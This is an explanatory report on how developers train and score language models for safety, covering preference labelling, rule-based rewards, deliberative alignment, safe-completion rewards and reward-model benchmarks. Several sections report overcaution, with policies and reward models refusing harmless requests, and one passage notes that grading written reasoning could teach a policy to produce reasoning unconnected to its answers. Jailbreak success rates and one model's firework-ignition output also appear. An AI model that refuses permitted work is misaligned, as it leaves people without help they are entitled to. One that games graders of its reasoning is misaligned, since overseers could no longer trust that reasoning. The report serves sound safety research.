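$$|\psi_i(\text{response A}) - \psi_i(\text{response B})| + \gamma \cdot \text{similarity}(\text{prompt}, \text{rule } i)$$

The first term is large when the two responses differ sharply on a rule. The second term favours rules related to the prompt, and γ sets its weight. The response with the higher average score on the five rules becomes the preferred one.

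Suppose five rules favour response A by 0.4 each, while the other 95 favour B by 0.03 each. B wins by 2.85 points to 2.0 if all 100 rules are counted, but A wins if only the five with the largest gaps are. Li and colleagues prove, for their mathematical model of labelling, that choosing the largest gaps yields the most information about which response is better. In practice, a large gap can also be a mistake. If the scoring model makes a large error on one response under one rule, that rule is likely to be among the five.

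Choosing five rules for each pair would save no work if every pair first had to be scored on all 100, so the team did that scoring once, for 63,000 pairs, and trained a small model to predict the five rules directly. They used this selector to label 1,000 new pairs, then further trained an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on those pairs. They call the resulting model RAMO.

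RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. RAMO's safety score on this benchmark rose from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest on the leaderboard in January 2025. Using five random rules gave 93.3, and letting GPT-4 pick the better response without any rules gave 93.4. RAMO improved on requests that a model should refuse, but its score fell from 96.4 to 93.2 on harmless requests containing alarming words, which a model should answer.

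The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues relabelled part of Anthropic's human preference data and trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original ones. The "should refuse" column below combines the paper's scores on four of the benchmark's five safety tests.

| Pairs used | Labels | Should refuse (490 items) | Should answer (250 items) | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
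| 1,000 | Rules | 94.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| 1,000 | Human | 90.7 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| 2,000 | Rules | 95.0 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| 2,000 | Human | 91.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 95.8 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| 5,000 | Human | 89.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 |

The rule-based labels get the higher overall score in every comparison. But two-thirds of the test items reward refusal, which gives an advantage to a reward model that leans towards refusing. If refusing and answering counted equally, the human labels would be ahead by 0.2 points with 1,000 pairs and 0.5 with 2,000, and the rule-based labels would be ahead by 0.8 with 5,000. Each figure averages only two training runs, so gaps this small are weak evidence that either kind of label is better. The rule-based labels do, however, make a reward model more cautious than the human labels do.

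The test also evaluates only the reward model. Li and colleagues did use RAMO to train two small policies, whose scores on another safety benchmark rose by 2.6 and 0.7 points, but they did not train a policy on the human labels for comparison.

### Where the responses come from

Developers who automate the labelling of preference pairs often automate the writing of the responses too. One shortcut is to mark a stronger model's response as preferred and the policy's own response as rejected. This requires no labeller, because the stronger model's response is presumably better.

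For safety training this works badly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO). They used the same 10,000 safety prompts each time and changed only the pairs. Then they gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4o scored 5 out of 5 for harm. The averages across the six models are:

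| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own, ranked best by a reward model | Policy's own, ranked worst | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Original dataset, chosen by people | Original dataset, rejected by people | 26% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 55% |
| Original dataset, chosen by people | Policy's own | 57% |

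Training on the policy's own responses, ranked by a reward model, gave the safest result for all six models. Responses that people had chosen did as badly as GPT-4o's when paired with responses from the policy. The problem therefore seems to be the mismatch between the paired responses, regardless of who wrote the preferred one.

Wang and colleagues think that the policy learns to recognise the source of a response instead of its safety. When one response in each pair came from GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a very simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses with hardly any errors. They could not find which differences revealed the source. On one model, 51% of responses were harmful. This rate changed to 49% after matching the lengths of the two responses, 60% after removing formatting differences, and 53% after matching their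 relevance. Another possible cause is that some of the policy's rejected responses were good refusals, which the training made less likely.

This supports the choice in *Constitutional AI*, made largely on a hunch, to have the policy write both responses in each pair. It doesn't show that a reward model labels better than people do, because the 14% and 26% rows differ in their responses as well as their labels, and the people judged text written by other models.

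The experiment also doesn't measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues found little difference between the methods in general abilities, but they tested models trained with general prompts, not the safety prompts. The safest models may simply refuse more often. In the paper's one printed example, the model trained on its own ranked responses refuses to write a hacking script and gives a stock line about its terms of service.

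### When the labeller is weaker than the policy

A developer training one of the most capable models may have no stronger model to label its responses. Lee and colleagues tested a labeller the same size as the policy, using the smallest PaLM 2 model to label summaries. It matched human choices 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the largest PaLM 2 model. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. With the largest model as labeller, the rate was 71%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

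A reward model trained on poor labels can still be good if the labelling errors are random. Random errors favour rude responses in some pairs and polite ones in others, so they largely cancel over thousands of pairs. If the labeller always misses the same kind of harm, the errors don't cancel, and the reward model learns to miss it too.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied how a reward model performs on unfamiliar data when its labels come from a clearly weaker model. They trained a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on half of a preference dataset with its original labels, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels alone. They tested both models on the same dataset and on others with the same broad aim but different prompts, writing styles and labelling rules.

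With harmlessness data and Llama models, the larger model gained this many percentage points of accuracy over the small one that had taught it:

| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmlessness pairs | +3.1 | +2.0 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.0 on RAIL |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.9 | +2.7 on Anthropic's, +2.3 on RAIL |
| RAIL, labelled on responsible-AI criteria | +1.0 | +2.4 on Anthropic's, +2.0 on PKU-SafeRLHF |

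On Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, the larger model beat an identical model trained on the original labels when both were tested on pairs from the same dataset. On other datasets the gain shrank, in one case to nothing. A developer who had tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have overestimated the gain on other data. The RAIL row doesn't fit this pattern, so the size of the drop is hard to predict.

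The poor transfer came mostly from the change of dataset, not the weak labels. Averaged over the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, the larger model trained on weak labels fell 6.37 points short of one trained on the new dataset's own labels. When Le and colleagues trained the same model on the first dataset's original labels, it still fell 5.22 points short, so the weak labels account for 1.15 points of the shortfall.

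They also propose a remedy, ANCHOR, which penalises the larger model when its internal representation of a response moves far from what it was before fine-tuning. This cut the weak labeller's share of the shortfall from 1.15 points to 0.23. ANCHOR can do little about the other 5.22 points, and neither can a better labeller, because they come from differences between the datasets. A developer who relabels a public harmlessness dataset with the best model available is still using somebody else's prompts and responses. If the developer borrows the labelling instructions too, the reward model also learns somebody else's definition of harm.

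## Scoring responses against written rules during training

Converting labelling instructions into preference pairs can lose some of the instructions. For example, a rule against lecturing the user affects the policy only if enough pairs contain a lecture and the reward model learns to penalise it. A developer can instead drop preference pairs for safety and have a language model check every response against the behaviour specification during training.

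*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI scored responses against written rules during training. The company has used the method since launching GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

### Turning a specification into yes-or-no questions

The specification in the study covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns one of three responses to each kind of request:

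- A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added. It is for requests such as instructions for a crime.
- A soft refusal acknowledges how the user feels, encourages them to seek help and declines the request. It is for people who talk about harming themselves.
- Compliance is for ordinary requests and for harmless ones on a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful sentence.

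Mu and colleagues found that language models judge responses more accurately when asked narrow questions than when given a whole specification at once. They therefore broke the rules into 21 true-or-false propositions about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's values, and that it includes disallowed content. The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the request. Encouraging the user to get professional help, for instance, is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard refusal.

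A separate language model, the grader, reads the conversation and one proposition, and may output only "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" is called a feature. Five more features combine the propositions into overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The team chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

The researchers used human safety labels to tune the grader. They generated 518 responses, marked which propositions were true of each, and reworded the grader's instructions by hand to fix its mistakes. Their largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy. It was almost always right about threatening language (99.6%) but less reliable about whether a response fully answered the request (82.9%). The researchers measured accuracy on the same responses they used for tuning, so accuracy on new responses may be lower.

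### One refusal through the formula

The grader's features then go into the reward. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the total is

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here each $\phi_i$ is a feature with weight $w_i$, and $r_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an ordinary scalar reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The method therefore replaces human preference data for safety but keeps it for helpfulness.

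Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. All the numbers below are invented, and only four propositions are included.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Apology (weight +1) | Refuses (+1) | Judgmental (−2) | Disallowed content (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.26 |
| "Only a criminal would ask. I won't help." | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
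| Instructions for the break-in | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.98 |

For the polite refusal, the sum is 0.4 + 0.95 + 0.98 − (2 × 0.02) − (3 × 0.01), or 2.26. The instructions would rank first on the helpfulness score alone, but they rank last once the rules are added.

To find the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two with flaws such as judgmental language, and one response with disallowed content. Nobody had to rank them, because the order followed from what the team had asked for, and automated checks confirmed that each response had the intended traits. For every pair of a better and a worse response, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

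$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - r_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. In the invented example, the polite refusal leads both other responses by more than one point. The judgmental refusal leads the instructions by only 0.47, which leaves a loss of 0.53. Changing the weight on disallowed content from −3 to −3.6 would widen that lead to 1.05 and remove the loss. Training on this loss would then stop widening the lead, which helps keep the rules from outweighing the helpfulness score.

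Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough. A developer who changes a rule can edit the propositions and refit.

### Results against human labels

Mu and colleagues trained one policy on helpfulness data alone, one with human safety labels added, and one with rule-based rewards. For the human labels, annotators who had spent several months on similar work rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then judged the policies' responses without knowing which policy each came from.

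| Safety signal | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it drops sharply if either is low. For percentages *a* and *b*, it is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Human labels score 2 × 100 × 84.7 / 184.7 = 91.7, and rule-based rewards score 2 × 97.3 × 97.0 / 194.3 = 97.1.

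The paper's headline result is F1, but the policy trained with no safety data also scores higher on F1 than the one trained on human safety labels. One reason is that 283 of the 353 test prompts were harmless, and the "not unsafe" figure seems to include the responses to those. The published percentages are consistent with 9 unsafe responses out of 330 for the policy trained with rule-based rewards and 21 for the one trained with no safety data. If all of these were responses to the 70 harmful prompts, the two policies failed on about 13% and 30% of those prompts.

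A larger test used 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The share of responses that were not unsafe was 69.3% with no safety data, 96.0% with rule-based rewards and 99.8% with human labels. Human labels therefore still did better on safety alone. By this measure, the policy trained on rules gave unsafe answers roughly 20 times as often as the one trained on human labels. The measure used the same propositions that supplied the training reward, but human labels also did better according to two other classifiers, with a ratio of about four to one.

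Training on human labels made the policy safer but also led it to refuse harmless requests. For example, the policy apologised and declined when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

A developer can also give the rules more weight. In tests on a smaller policy, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and multiplied them by ten. The policy then scored 98.6% on not being unsafe and 87.7% on not over-refusing, compared with 99.3% and 75.3% with human labels. (The appendix appears to swap two column headings for most rows of these results, so the figures here follow the reading that fits the paper's text.) Some of the safety gap in the main experiment therefore reflects how strongly the team chose to apply the rules.

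### Whether the human baseline was fair

The human safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, and helpfulness comparisons made up the rest. The first policy trained on the safety labels scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

The researchers traced this to their own instructions. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses but had not specified how many harmless prompts should come with a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. Refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The 84.7% comes from the policy trained on the repaired data. A policy trained on labels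 collected with the right balance from the start might have done better.

In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The written rules avoid this problem only because someone anticipated it and counted specific resources as a flaw in a soft refusal.

The evaluation may also have favoured the rules. The researchers labelled the gold set, tuned the grader and judged the final responses, so the rule-based policy was learning their own reading of the specification. The annotators, who had to work from instructions, disagreed with the automatic labels on about 15% of the prompts marked as ones to answer. Some refusals that the researchers counted as mistakes may reflect the annotators' stricter reading.

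To test whether the rules made better use of human effort, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data down to 518 completions, the number they had labelled for the grader. These are the results for the smaller policy:

| Safety signal | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, 518 completions | 94.9% | 71.5% | 81.5 |
| Human labels, full set | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 |
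| Rule-based rewards | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 |

The run with 518 completions was about as safe as the run with rule-based rewards but refused far more harmless requests, although the paper calls it "slightly worse" on both measures. Training on the full human set of more than 20,000 completions made the policy safer but reduced over-refusal by only about four percentage points, so the over-refusal was probably due more to the content of the data than to the amount.

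This comparison is rough because different people labelled the two small sets. The rule-based policy also benefited from thousands of synthetic responses, and the ideal ones also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Still, 518 labels seem much more useful for tuning a grader than for training a reward model.

Developers can also combine rules with human labels. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3%, although unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. With a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, over-refusal fell from 19.9% to 9.2% and unsafe responses fell slightly. A developer whose specification has changed may therefore be able to use rules to correct for old labels instead of discarding them.

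### Letting the judge read the specification

Rule-based rewards still require someone to break the specification into propositions. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that gives the judge the specification itself and also teaches the text to the policy. OpenAI developed the method for o1 and later models that reason in writing before they answer.

1. The developers train a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
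2. They give it safety prompts together with the relevant part of the specification. The model reasons about which rules apply and then answers.
3. A judge with access to the specification filters the results.
4. The developers remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. The model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
5. During reinforcement learning, the same judge scores new responses, again with access to the specification.

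People write the specification, and the policy learns its text, but no one labels any completions. In Anthropic's constitutional method, by contrast, the policy never learned the text of the principles.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and at answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This shows that a developer can train a strong model for safety without human-labelled completions. It is unclear whether the judge's scores were better than human labels would have been, because no version of o1 was trained on human labels, and o1's better results may come from reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o does not do.

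The judge does not grade the written reasoning during reinforcement learning, as Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out. If it did, the policy could learn to write reasoning that scores well but has little to do with how it reaches its answers.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since tried versions of the method on open models. Wang, Tu and colleagues, in *STAR-1*, reduced the training set to about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning from stronger models, using a guard classifier as both the filter and the reward.

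Pathmanathan and Huang's models kept some of the unsafe behaviour they had before safety training. When a model gave an unsafe answer, it would often give a safe one if asked again. The unsafe answers also left the model in an internal state closer to that of the original model. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one least like the original model's. Even after reinforcement learning, this cut the success rate of attacks by 22% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, so the reward had left a good deal of avoidable harm in place. However, these models are much smaller than OpenAI's, and a guard classifier checks a fixed list of harms instead of reading a specification, so the result may not carry over to a model like o1.

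### Scoring degrees of safety

A specification that sorts requests into "answer" and "refuse" gives poor guidance when the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI's o3, trained with deliberative alignment, gave full details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same details was worded more suspiciously.

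Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5. The rules now concern the response instead of the request, and ask whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm. One model scores the response's safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

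When scores are added, as in rule-based rewards, a very helpful answer can make up for a safety penalty. When they are multiplied, a response with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. Take a question about how car thieves work, again with invented numbers:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
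| Overview of common methods | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with a few usable details | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The weakness of this formula, shown in the last row, is that a mild violation can earn more than a fully safe answer if it is helpful enough. A lot therefore depends on how severely the judge scores borderline responses, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about an apology.

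Responses also earn a higher helpfulness score for explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives. Under the 2024 rules, a hard refusal was less than ideal if it included anything else, so refusals that earned full marks in 2024 would score poorly a year later. Human preference labels collected under the old rules would have become outdated in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues tested the new safety training against refusal training, using two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were otherwise the same. Human reviewers compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of responses safe with the new training and 87% with refusal training. They found the new version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's rules, so their ratings help check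 whether the automated scores match what people outside the company consider safe.

The automated evaluation is less convincing on helpfulness. Scores for malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the scale gives a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition. Unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour also became slightly more common, though they were probably less severe. Neither version was trained on human safety labels instead of the automated reward, so the experiment can't show which source is better. It does suggest that rewriting the rules can improve a policy without new preference data.

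### A separate rubric for each prompt

The 2024 method applied the same list of propositions to every request of a given type. Developers can also write a rubric for each prompt, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for judging the response. For a question about painkillers, the criteria might be that the response gives a safe maximum dose and acknowledges signs that the user is in danger. According to the survey, vague wording and criteria that are too broad or too narrow can affect training.

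Most of this work concerns tasks such as medical reasoning and following instructions. *RUBAS* (2026) extends it to the safety of agents, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Its rubrics cover the whole series of actions, since an agent can cause harm during the task and still finish with a harmless message. The paper describes this use of rubrics as underexplored.

A gold set is harder to build when the rubric changes with every prompt. OpenAI's researchers could check 21 propositions against 518 responses, but a developer with thousands of different rubrics, many written by a model, can check only a sample and may miss an odd criterion.

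### When the specification relies on judgement

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer.

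Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the red lines unchanged, so a grader can keep checking for disallowed content much as before.

Fixed rules about style are harder to justify now. Several of the 21 propositions from 2024 cover things like disclaimers or whether the model refers to itself in the third person. If the right style depends on the user, a fixed penalty will sometimes be wrong. Mu and colleagues suggested using a reward model trained on human preferences to judge qualities that are hard to write down as rules, and those qualities may now include more of a response's style.

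Judgement is the hardest part of a response to score. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the new Spec in which a user wants to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can help the user think again, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A grader can easily tell whether a response contains an apology, but careful readers may disagree about whether it helped the user reflect or pressured them into changing their mind, since that depends on the context.

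A judge that reads the whole specification, as in deliberative alignment, can consider cases that no proposition covers. But its mistakes are harder to locate, because a single verdict doesn't show which rule the judge misapplied. It also needs difficult examples to learn from or be tested on. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and help little with hard cases. A developer would therefore have to find hard cases and have people label them.

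OpenAI has not explained how it will score behaviour under the new Spec. It is exploring new training methods and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. The change may also be smaller in practice than it looks. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one. For a developer with a specification like this, yes-or-no checks still suit the firm limits. Human labelling effort is better spent on cases that call for judgement, where nobody yet knows how often the judge is wrong.

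## Choosing a reward model: architecture, size and benchmark scores

Once developers have settled the rules, they still need a reward model to apply them. Many download an existing one, which they choose by its score on a public benchmark. Small models often have the highest safety scores, but the benchmarks mostly test whether a model can recognise a proper refusal. In OpenAI's experiments, a small grader led the policy to refuse too much.

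### From a response to a score

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and the response together and writes nothing. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, give the calculation as

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}\,\mathbf{W}_r$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers the model computes at the end of the response, and $\mathbf{W}_r$ is an equally long list of weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each list has 4,096 entries, so the scoring layer is tiny and nearly all the computation happens in the language model underneath.

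Each score takes one pass through the network. The main requirement is memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs about 140. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a full test takes about 8 minutes for an average 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one.

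A single number doesn't show why a response scored badly. A reward model with several heads has separate scoring layers on the same body, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The extra layers add almost no computation, but the developer has to decide how to combine their scores. In *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that read images as well as text, the combination depends on the request. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and chose weights for the two ratings. A response rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness gets a total of 2 if only helpfulness counts, and 0.5 if the two count equally.

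Wen and colleagues compared three ways to learn that total:

- The single-head model learns only the total.
- The sequential model first learns helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers then freeze those two heads and train a small network to turn their scores into a total.
- The parallel model learns helpfulness, harmlessness and the total at the same time.

Each reward model was tested on held-out pairs of responses whose ratings differed by at least two points, by counting how often it gave the better response the higher score.

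| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | (no separate score) | (no separate score) | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Wen and colleagues think the sequential model does worse because errors in the first two heads carry over into the total. Another likely reason is that its final network receives only the two scores, not the prompt, so it cannot determine which weights apply. The single-head model receives the prompt, but it is trained on one label per response, while the parallel model is trained on three. GPT-4o produced all the labels, so the table shows how well each design imitates GPT-4o. The table covers only the reward models, not policies trained on them.

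A developer can instead keep safety out of the reward and treat it as a separate cost, as with the cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays under a limit. Each response earns

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

where *c* is the cost and λ rises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. This usually means keeping a second model in memory, and someone has to set the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a few dangerous responses can slip through if the rest are harmless enough.

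Wen and colleagues reproduced this method with their own reward models, trying four limits and keeping the best. They compared the resulting policy with one trained with the parallel reward and none of the paper's other additions, and neither was clearly safer. On one jailbreak benchmark, attacks succeeded 43% of the time against the policy with the separate cost and 39% against the one with the parallel reward. On another benchmark the order reversed. The policy with the separate cost beat the original model on harmlessness in 62% of comparisons, against 53% for the parallel reward.

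An automated judge needs no new layer, and a developer can change its rules by editing its instructions. Writing out its reasons takes extra compute, because the model needs another pass through the network for every word or part of a word. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, trained a policy on 12,000 prompts with eight responses to each, so going through the prompts once required 96,000 ratings. OpenAI's rule-based grader avoided the compute needed for written reasons by answering only "yes" or "no", but it had to check between 13 and 18 propositions for each response.

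Written reasons are most useful when the judge has to work something out. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in subjects such as maths and programming. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on it with little reasoning and 86% with a lot. The best 8-billion-parameter scalar model in the paper's main series scored 80% without written reasoning.

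Guard classifiers supply the threshold between safe and unsafe responses that a scalar reward model lacks. But if one is used as the training reward, a model that refuses every request gets the maximum score. The classifier's list of harms may also differ from the developer's rules. Mu and colleagues ran three automated checks on the same responses from a policy trained without safety data. The grader built on OpenAI's own rules flagged 31% as unsafe, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 26%, and Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 14%.

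The smallest reward models use bidirectional encoders. Most language models read from left to right, so they process each word using only the words before it, while a bidirectional encoder also uses the words after it. Encoders are poor at writing long text, but a reward model doesn't need to write. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) adapts an encoder with 400 million parameters into a reward model called TinyRM. It reads a prompt and two responses, followed by a sentence saying that the better option is choice *blank*, and fills in the blank with 0 or 1.

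TinyRM's safety version picked the better response in 89.3% of the safety pairs in RewardBench, the benchmark that RewardBench 2 replaces. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Pan acknowledges, because TinyRM sees both responses at once, while reward models in the official test score each one separately. This also makes TinyRM awkward to train with, since it can't score a single response. Ranking eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, though a model that fits in less than one gigabyte can make them with little compute.

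### What the safety benchmarks test

Four public benchmarks for reward models include a safety section. In all four, language models or automated methods helped produce the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task in the safety part | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Score the better of two responses higher; 490 items call for a refusal and 250 for an answer | Partly automatic construction, then a manual check |
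| RewardBench 2 | Give the top score to the right response out of four; 450 items | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every item |
| RM-Bench | Score the better of two closely matched responses higher, even if the worse one has the better style | The makers generated pairs with controlled differences |
| RMB | Score the less harmful response highest, in pairs and in larger groups | GPT-4 rated responses against principles for each request, and people checked the quality |

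Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model has to pick the right response out of two on RewardBench and out of four on RewardBench 2, so guessing gets 50% on the first and 25% on the second. If a reward model orders any two responses correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the three comparisons needed to pick the right response out of four with probability *p*³. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would then score only 73% on RewardBench 2.

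The safety prompts in RewardBench 2 come from CoCoNot, a published set of requests that a model should fully or partly decline. Each item has one response that declines and three that comply. Malik and colleagues had trouble finding responses that complied, because most recent models declined correctly, so they used weaker models, including one chosen for its low safety, and tried simple jailbreaks on others. They also dropped categories where people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions.

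These choices make the labels more reliable but the test easier. A benchmark that contrasts a proper refusal with open compliance has few of the borderline answers that Al Hasan and Biswas's graders disagreed on.

The correct response in RewardBench 2's safety section is always a refusal, so a reward model that gave every refusal a high score would get close to 100%. That reward model would also teach a policy to refuse harmless requests, and the safety score would not show it. The original RewardBench partly avoids this problem by including some requests that a model should answer.

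The benchmark's rules may also differ from the developer's. In one RewardBench 2 item, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The response marked correct is a refusal that cites infection and scarring. A developer whose behaviour specification allows help with risky hobbies, given with a warning about hygiene, would want the opposite label.

### Scores by type and size

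The RewardBench 2 scores below date from mid-2025, so they are more useful for comparing types of model than for choosing a specific model today. This is especially true of the two prompted judges, whose makers have since replaced them with much stronger models.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Safety | Average over all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | Scalar | 8 billion | 96.7 | 84.1 |
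| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70 billion | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | Scalar | 3 billion | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5) | Judge trained to apply rubrics | 72 billion | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Allen Institute's own recipe | Scalar | 8 billion | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | Not published | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| Allen Institute's own recipe | Scalar | 70 billion | 88.4 | 76.1 |
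| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | Not published | 88.1 | 79.5 |

Some of these differences are too small to matter. With 450 prompts, the gap between 96.7 and 96.4 is one prompt, and the gap between 89.6 and 88.4 is about five. The standard error of a score near 90% is about 1.4 points.

The two Allen Institute models used the same training data, and the larger one was no better on safety. It scored higher overall, mostly because of gains on factual accuracy (81.3 against 74.3) and on questions with several equally good answers. Size seems to help most when scoring depends on factual knowledge, and recognising a refusal takes little knowledge.

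Size still matters among the smallest models. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, trained every model in its Skywork-Reward-V2 series on the same 26 million preference pairs. The RMB harmlessness scores below come from the benchmark's harder format, in which the reward model has to find the best of several responses.

| Base model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 safety | RMB harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
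| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 93.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.7 | 82.8 |

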